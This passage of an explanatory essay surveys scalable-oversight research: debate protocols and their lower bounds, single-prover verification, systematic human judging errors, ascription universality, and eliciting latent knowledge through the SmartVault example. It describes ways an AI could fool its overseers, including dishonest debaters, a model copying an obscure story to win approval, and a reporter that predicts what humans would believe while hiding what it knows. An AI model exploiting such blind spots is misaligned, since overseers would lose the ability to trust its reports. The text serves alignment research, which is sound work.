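2. Bob solves the dual program. If ρ is above the limit, Alice loses.
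3. Otherwise, Bob picks subquestion i with probability t(i) / Σ t(j), where the sum covers all q subquestions. The debate continues with Alice's answer to the one he picked.

After d levels, a person answers the last subquestion, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's. The theorem again assumes that the person's answer is correct.

The theorem is that if Alice's first answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, where ρ is now the agreed limit. Suppose her answer at some level is wrong and she passes both checks. Let B be the set of subquestions she answered incorrectly. Reversing her answers to the subquestions in B makes all the subanswers right, so the aggregator then gives the right answer to the current question. That differs from Alice's answer, so B is a sensitive block.

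The weights t(i) in B therefore add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a subquestion in B with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has another wrong answer to defend. This happens at all d levels with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, in which case she loses when the person answers the last question, or sooner if she fails a check along the way.

Suppose the limit is 4, there are three levels, and every split is a majority vote over 99 subclaims. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves, but Bob catches a wrong answer in at least one of every 4³ = 64 debates on average. If they repeat the debate 293 times, he has a 99 per cent chance of catching a wrong answer at least once. This requires at most 293 human judgements. Alice answers 297 subquestions in each debate, or about 87,000 in all. An honest Alice wins every time, provided she can answer the subquestions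 and find splits that stay within the limit.

If every subclaim at every level has to be true, the guaranteed chance is only 1 in 970,299, and checking every leaf would be quicker. The guaranteed chance also shrinks as levels are added. In the RSA-2048 argument, each split into two ranges has a ρ of only 2, but narrowing the smaller factor's range to a single number takes about 1,024 levels, so Bob's guaranteed chance would be 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴. If Alice had to finish in three levels, she would need a vast number of ranges at each level, and ρ would be as large as that number.

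This protocol has a guarantee for each individual question, unlike prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also Alice's best strategy whatever Bob does, and Bob's sampling rule works regardless of Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier and more stable.

But Bob's calculation isn't always easy. About 2.5 × 10¹⁵ sets of 17 papers would overturn the claim about 66 papers. He can avoid listing them because the papers play identical roles, but a complicated aggregator with many subclaims may not allow this shortcut.

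The main disagreement is about how many important questions have stable arguments. Li and colleagues consider the requirement natural, because an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements shouldn't collapse when one judgement changes. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough. Mathematical proofs are a difficulty, since one false step can ruin them. The prover-estimator paper suggests having a computer check the mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest. This could work if the two kinds of claim separate cleanly, but an engineering decision may depend on a long chain of judgements that are all essential and that no computer can check.

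### A matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without knowing more about human judgement. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker, show it the whole tree, and let it exchange any messages it likes with Alice. The checker can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. If every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is wrong with probability at most ε must ask at least

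(1 − 2ε) · ρᵈ

questions. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 1 per cent error rate, it needs at least 63. The protocol achieves the same error rate with 293, which is nearly five times as many, and this ratio stays about the same however deep the tree is.

To prove the one-level case, we choose a sensitive block B at random, with probability proportional to its weight w(B). Any given subclaim is in the chosen block with probability at most 1/ρ, so a checker that asks m questions asks about something in the block with probability at most m/ρ, on average over the blocks. For at least one block, then, the probability is at most m/ρ. Reversing the human answers in that block changes the right conclusion, but the checker usually gets the same answers as before. For more levels, we choose a block at the top, then a block within each chosen subclaim, and so on, so the factors of 1/ρ multiply.

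The lower bound is consistent with the result that doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgement, because the bound also counts the questions Bob asks, and in doubly-efficient debate he has to predict human judgements throughout the tree. The bound also depends on the leaf questions all being different, since a single answer would be enough if they were all the same. And it applies to a given tree, so Alice may be able to reduce the number of questions by finding a more robust argument for the same conclusion.

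### Looking inside the black box

The most important condition is that human judgement is a black box, meaning the checker can ask for answers but can't examine how the person arrives at them. Debate might do better if this condition could be relaxed. The best-known precedent is Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, which underlies the games where coin tosses replace Bob and a single prover has to convince the judge, or verifier.

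The proof turns the question into algebra by replacing "x and y" with xy, and "not x" with 1 − x. These expressions give the right results when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values for other numbers. The verifier tests the prover's claims at random numbers. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a random test is very likely to expose a false claim.

This doesn't work for a person's judgement. A computer can store a question to a person as a string of 0s and 1s, but a string with a 5 as its third bit isn't a question, so there is no human answer to use in the test. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods will carry over to people, because the methods would require something like the source code of human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that IP = PSPACE can fail when the computation includes a black box, which is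 why they needed a second debater.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, try to do without the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful. They accept that a single prover can't handle every computation that uses an oracle, because the verifier has to check all the oracle's answers if the result depends on all of them. But for circuits in which some gates query an oracle, they show that a single prover is enough in two special cases.

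In the first case, the circuit's output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover writes down every question and answer and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents her from changing it later. She then proves that the circuit produces the claimed output from that list. The verifier checks on the order of 1/ε randomly chosen entries with the oracle. He will probably find a wrong answer if more than a fraction ε are wrong, and otherwise the output is still right. This version is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues have another version that works against any prover, but it takes more rounds and usually more questions.

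Spot checks of this kind resemble Bob's sampling, except that they treat all the answers alike. For Alice's claim that 66 of 99 papers support her, a uniform check finds one of the 17 false answers with probability 17/99. Bob raises this to 17/66 by ignoring the papers that Alice says are against her. Over three levels of such votes, the chances fall to about 1 in 200 for uniform checks and 1 in 60 for Bob.

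The prover's work differs much more. In the protocol of Chen and colleagues, she has to run the whole circuit, which everyone must agree on in advance. In the debate, Alice answers only the subquestions along one path and can decide how to split each one when she reaches it. Using a single prover saves human time and removes the need for an opponent, but the prover still has to do the full computation.

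Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people for each judgement and taking the majority answer. This makes each judgement more reliable, but it doesn't make the argument much less fragile. If all 99 subclaims have to be true and three people judge each one, two wrong answers out of 297 can still change the result if they are about the same subclaim.

In their second case, the oracle itself is a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier needs to ask it only one question. The lower bound does not apply because the oracle is no longer a black box. Any database, including a stored copy of the web, can be converted into this form, but nobody has a polynomial for what a person would say about a transit plan. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Researchers could examine such a model's code, but a proof about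 its answers would apply to a real person only where the model predicts that person's answers correctly.

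## When the last question goes to a human judge

Most of these debates end with one small question that a person answers. The theorems limit how often a false claim can survive until then, but not how often the person makes a mistake, because they define the correct answer as whatever the person says.

### Correct by definition

In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correct answer to a leaf question as the human-judgement oracle's reply. The correct answer to any higher question is what the aggregator produces from the correct answers below it. So the correct answer to the top question is the one people would reach if they judged every leaf and combined the results without error. Debate can reproduce the result of that enormous review with very few human judgements, but it also reproduces any mistakes people would have made in judging the leaves.

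Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, but 20 of those 66 use a statistical test that doesn't suit their data. Then only 46 papers support the conclusion, which is not a majority. But if human raters wouldn't notice the problem, the correct total by this definition is 66, so a debater who says 46 counts as wrong and can expect to lose.

The definition suits some questions better than others. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts laws and contracts. If two firms disagree about a clause, a court decides what it means, so human judgement settles the matter. Human judgement can't settle whether a bridge will stand, and for questions like that the theorems are useful only if people usually get the leaf questions right. UK AISI describes the aim as reducing hard problems to easier ones "where human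 judgment can be relied upon".

### Slips, shared mistakes and disagreements

A person may answer badly because of a momentary slip or a misconception that most other people share. Some questions also have no agreed answer, so one person's reply is no more correct than another's.

Suppose we put the same leaf question to nine people, who answer yes or no independently, and we take the majority answer.

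| Share of people who would answer correctly | Chance that the majority of nine is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 98% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 20% | 2% |

If people's errors are occasional slips, voting removes most of them, as it does with a model's answers, and so does asking one careful person several times. But if 80 per cent of people share a misconception, the vote is wrong 98 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking one person chosen at random. We can't tell from the votes which situation we are in, because about eight people in ten agree in both.

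Better instructions can correct a shared mistake if we know what causes it. If raters forget about maintenance when they judge the cost of a transit line, we can tell them to include it. Chen and colleagues also suggest rephrasing the question, which helps when the wording misleads raters. Neither remedy works when raters lack the relevant knowledge, such as which statistical test suits which data, unless someone who has that knowledge puts it in the instructions.

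When a question has no agreed answer, voting measures the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. Suppose 55 per cent of a city's residents think faster journeys would justify a year of disruption in one neighbourhood. A survey of 1,000 people can estimate this figure to within about three percentage points, but it can't show that the 55 per cent are right. Clearer instructions help only if people disagree because they pictured different amounts of disruption.

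In one version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice predicts what share of raters will agree. This avoids the problem because that share is a fact, but somebody still has to decide whose opinions count and how large a share is enough.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate works when the oracle is always wrong about certain questions. They add that developers often train a model on a limited number of samples to imitate human raters, which gives the oracle another source of error.

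### Three worries from 2018

Irving and colleagues already raised several doubts about human judges when they proposed debate. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's beliefs. A debate follows a single line of argument, so if Bob relies on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects, he may lose even though his argument is sound.

They list several possible remedies. Several randomly chosen judges could vote, but by the arithmetic above this helps only if most of them are right. Better judges could get more weight, and independent tests might identify them, since earlier psychological research had partly predicted belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Irving and colleagues also suggest comparing each judge with the majority, but this would count against anyone who is right when most people are wrong.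 Instructions may help too, since people can score higher on science tests when told to answer from what is known instead of what they believe. The evidence on time pressure was mixed.

Trained debaters would probably learn to influence the judge's bias as well. This is good if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and bad if it is harder.

A second worry is that an argument may depend on concepts the judge doesn't have. Suppose the debaters agree that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique (these are terms from category theory, a branch of mathematics). They also agree that the free functor from sets to groups is left adjoint to a forgetful functor, but Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that this follows from what she has accepted, and rule against her. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy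 about this example, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. The method also requires an argument whose form can be checked without understanding its content. An experienced engineer who calls a design "fragile" may be using a concept that nobody can reduce to formal rules.

The third worry is that debate examines one consideration at a time, but some evidence has to be weighed together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing protocols still have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose we have ten reports that a component is safe, each twice as likely to appear if the component is safe as if it isn't. If we start with even odds and the reports are independent, the odds of safety rise to 1,024 to 1. If all ten rely on the same laboratory test, the odds are only 2 to 1.

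A judge who reads any one of these reports will find nothing wrong with it. Bob can win by pointing out the shared test if he knows about it. It is harder to say how much to discount the reports if their authors merely trained at the same university or used the same AI model to analyse their data.

### Admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues reply that debaters don't have to answer questions the judge can't settle, because she can reward a well-defended admission of ignorance, as she does when a debate would take too long. On the vacation question, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To rebut this, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali, and his rebuttal would fail if Alaska had an advantage that the judge couldn't compare with it.

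This works well for questions with no agreed answer, because Alice can point to the disagreement. It helps less when the judge has a misconception, because a judge who is confidently wrong sees no reason to accept that the question is too hard for her, and she is the one Alice has to persuade.

The reward also has to be set at the right level. Irving and colleagues say we would notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless. We might not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice gives a confident answer when she should admit ignorance, and Bob can't win by objecting.

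### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving (2025) propose a way to protect debate from mistakes that people make consistently. They assume that human judgement is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of the possible leaf questions in advance. If the debate reaches a marked question, he replaces the human answer with any answer he likes.

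If Alice's claim is false and Bob knows which questions people get wrong, he can mark exactly those questions and fill in the right answers. The debate then goes as it would with a perfect judge, so a protocol that is safe with a perfect judge remains safe. But a dishonest Bob can mark questions people get right and fill in wrong answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can therefore win only with an argument that still works under any set of errors up to the limit.

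We can see the drawback in the example of the 99 papers, if we count each paper equally. Twenty of Alice's 66 papers have a flaw that raters miss. To defeat her false majority, Bob has to overturn 17 answers, so ε must be at least 17.2 per cent. But then an honest Alice needs 67 sound papers to win. With 66 she loses, because a dishonest Bob can overturn 17 of them.

The value of ε also depends on which questions researchers use to measure it. People might be wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, while a debater trained to win learns to steer every debate towards the ones they get wrong. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by measuring errors on the questions that trained debaters produce. They can observe which questions those are, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

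Bob's list of marked questions would also be far too long to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking him whether to reject each question as it comes up. They reset Cliff after every question, so he can't change his policy during the debate, and test him on sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Hilton and Irving don't yet know how to avoid this.

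One commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without a source of right answers. The reply was that teams of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. This gives the strongest protection that still allows useful progress, which may be less than the developers need.

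The commenter also gave a pessimistic analogy. Suppose the oracle answers whether a given computer program ever stops, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to that program, so Bob could overturn all of them. Alice would then struggle to win unless she could prove her claim without the oracle. The same could happen with an obscure question about the world if only a few human judgements are relevant to it.

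### Ascription universality

Even a judge who answers every question correctly may miss something that a trained model has worked out. Suppose a model is asked to write original stories but copies one from an obscure book. A judge who doesn't know the book may reward the model for originality.

Amplification has the same weakness, because the person and copies of the model together produce the answers that train the next version. If the model can work out something that they can't, even together, they may reward a harmful answer. Christiano therefore wanted an overseer at least as well informed as any simpler computation it oversees. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he calls this property ascription universality, and says that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting one another, has it.

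The definition requires a way to determine what a computation believes. We can ask a question-answering system A directly, while Christiano allows several approaches for an arbitrary computation C.

- We can treat C's outputs as answers in some code.
- We can assume that C is trying to achieve something and work out which beliefs would explain its choices. If a chess program gives up a pawn for a better position, we can infer how much it thinks a pawn is worth.
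- We can ask how C's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for some number, and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, we can say that it knows the number is prime.

These methods may ascribe different beliefs to the same computation. Christiano doesn't choose between them, but requires A to be better informed than C under every reasonable one. By "reasonable", he roughly means that the method doesn't itself do the reasoning it credits to the computation. A program that always prints "yes" doesn't know any mathematics, although some of its answers will be true.

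"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything, since even true information sometimes moves a belief in the wrong direction. A traveller who learns that her first train is late may conclude that she will miss her connection, and be wrong because the second train is late too. Christiano instead asks whose beliefs we would trust. Let E stand for our own expectations, E₁ for A's and E₂ for those we ascribe to C. Then A dominates C, from our point of view, if

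E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever we learn about what A and C believe, our best estimate of X is what we expect A's estimate to be. If A gives a bridge a 70 per cent chance of failing and C gives it 20 per cent, we say 70 per cent. Hearing C's estimate makes no difference, because we expect A to have taken into account anything useful that C knows.

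No fixed system can dominate every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated than it is. Christiano therefore allows a different system, A[C], for each computation C, ideally with only slightly more computing power than C. This family of systems is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. In a practical version, A[C] could use C itself, for example by letting debaters inspect a neural network while it trains.

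This is a demanding property. Suppose C searches through many programs, finds one that labels old photographs correctly, and runs it on a new photograph. We have good reason to trust the result even if nobody understands the program, so A has to extract whatever the program has computed about the new photograph.

Christiano sketches how HCH might do this if the program reasons by deduction from a few axioms. HCH could check how well the axioms explain the old data, conclude that they are probably true, and then repeat the deductions for the new case. This would be harder if the program reasoned in an alien way, for example by filling in a large table of numbers, because HCH would also have to work out which facts the numbers represent. Christiano is tentatively hopeful, but says his main worry is computations that work but are opaque.

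### Objections to the definition

In the discussion of Christiano's post, one reader asked what happens if X is a random number we have just thought of. A can't know the number, so we shouldn't adopt A's estimate, and the equation fails. Christiano agreed that his definition requires A to know every particular fact we know, and he said he would prefer a definition without this requirement.

The reader suggested a weaker condition, in which A's estimate of X only has to tell us everything useful that we could learn from A's and C's beliefs. This condition fails too, as Christiano showed with a counterexample. Suppose X is one of two quantities, and only we know which. A knows that the first is 10 and the second is 90, so it estimates X as 50. We know that X is the second quantity, so we learn more from A's belief about that quantity than from its estimate of X.

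Another reader argued that behaviour doesn't determine beliefs. A chess program that makes a bad move may have misjudged the position, or may have judged it correctly and chosen badly. We can't infer what the program believes without first assuming how rational it is. Christiano's definition reduces this problem by covering every reasonable interpretation, but it depends heavily on the word "reasonable", which he calls its biggest source of informality.

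An attempt to make HCH safer creates a further difficulty. Christiano expects that people who read arbitrarily complex inputs might behave badly, so he imagines limiting each person to a small range of inputs. This would also cut them off from some of their own knowledge, so the system could be universal only from the viewpoint of somebody who knows less than we do. A reader saw no reason to trust that viewpoint. Christiano answered that if somebody ignorant of chemistry would expect an AI to turn out well, we should be fairly reassured, even though the AI might cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would foresee. He also called the problem a sign that the definition was deficient.

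The definition is subjective in any case, because it requires only that we trust A, not that A deserves it. Christiano defends this by saying that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, so a method that removes this expectation removes the original reason for worry. But if we share a misconception with the human judges, their mistaken answer could pass the test because we would trust it too.

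### What the system knows and what a person would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study the simpler question of whether overseers can train a model to report information that it already has and they don't.

The main example is the SmartVault, a building where an AI system controls the equipment that protects a diamond. For each plan the system considers, a trained model predicts what the security camera would show. People rate examples of this footage, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating.

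Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief replace it with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera. The footage looks equally good in all cases, and the plans may be too complicated for people to follow. But to predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the fake or the false picture, so it must contain the information that the diamond is gone.

Anyone can understand the question "Is the diamond still there?" It has a factual answer and doesn't require the long deliberation that Christiano once used to define the best action. The obvious approach is to add a part to the predictor, called the reporter, that answers such questions. People can train the reporter on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully in harder ones.

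Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator instead predicts what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the footage.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
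|---|---|---|
| The diamond is plainly in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief plainly takes it | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a fake that nobody could spot | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, because people can't label the third correctly. If people mislabel some of the training data, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

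Christiano and colleagues consider how to collect more revealing data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will be fooled, so a reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer and scores badly.

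But a reporter could also imitate an ideal observer who checks all 100. Such a reporter would pass this training and still miss a weakness that no person could think of, and a more capable AI might exploit that kind of weakness.

They believe that debate and iterated amplification don't solve the problem either, even if researchers overcome every other objection to them. Both methods help people notice more, so they can label harder cases correctly. But the labels still record what people conclude with that help. A reporter can therefore learn to predict what people would conclude after watching a debate. When the debate leaves people mistaken, this again differs from reporting what the predictor knows.

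The argument shows only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it could fail, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. They hope the direct translator could be more natural to learn, because the predictor has already done most of the computation it needs. However, people would need some way to favour it, since they can't tell the two apart using their own judgements.

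### Does debate make judges more accurate?

Experiments can at least test whether people judge better with help. Irving and colleagues built a website where two human debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a human judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob might claim it is a blade of grass. Alice can reply that grass would continue above or below the spot. They go on until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie successfully. They didn't run a formal experiment, and they accepted that success with cats and dogs would be weak evidence about complex moral questions.

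Later experiments mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe some signs that debate led to more accurate judgements on standard sets of questions. But models don't necessarily share people's biases, so these results can't show how well human judges would do.

In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple methods help human judges. They found that the judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

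Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge knows the answers to ten of the other 20. If she relies on her own knowledge for those ten and accepts the model's answers to the rest, she gets 90 right. An experimenter might credit the debate with the extra ten, even if she learned nothing from it. If a better model gets 98 right and she knows the answer to only one of the two it misses, her own knowledge adds only one correct answer.

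To measure what debate adds, an experimenter therefore has to compare judges who see a debate with equally knowledgeable judges who don't, and with someone who simply accepts the model's answer. The questions the model gets wrong matter most, and better models get fewer wrong. If a model is right 98 per cent of the time, an experimenter needs about 5,000 questions to find 100 mistakes. The experimenter also has to know the right answers, so the questions must be ones that people can check somehow. In the SmartVault, a human simulator and a direct translator may give the same reply to questions that people can check.
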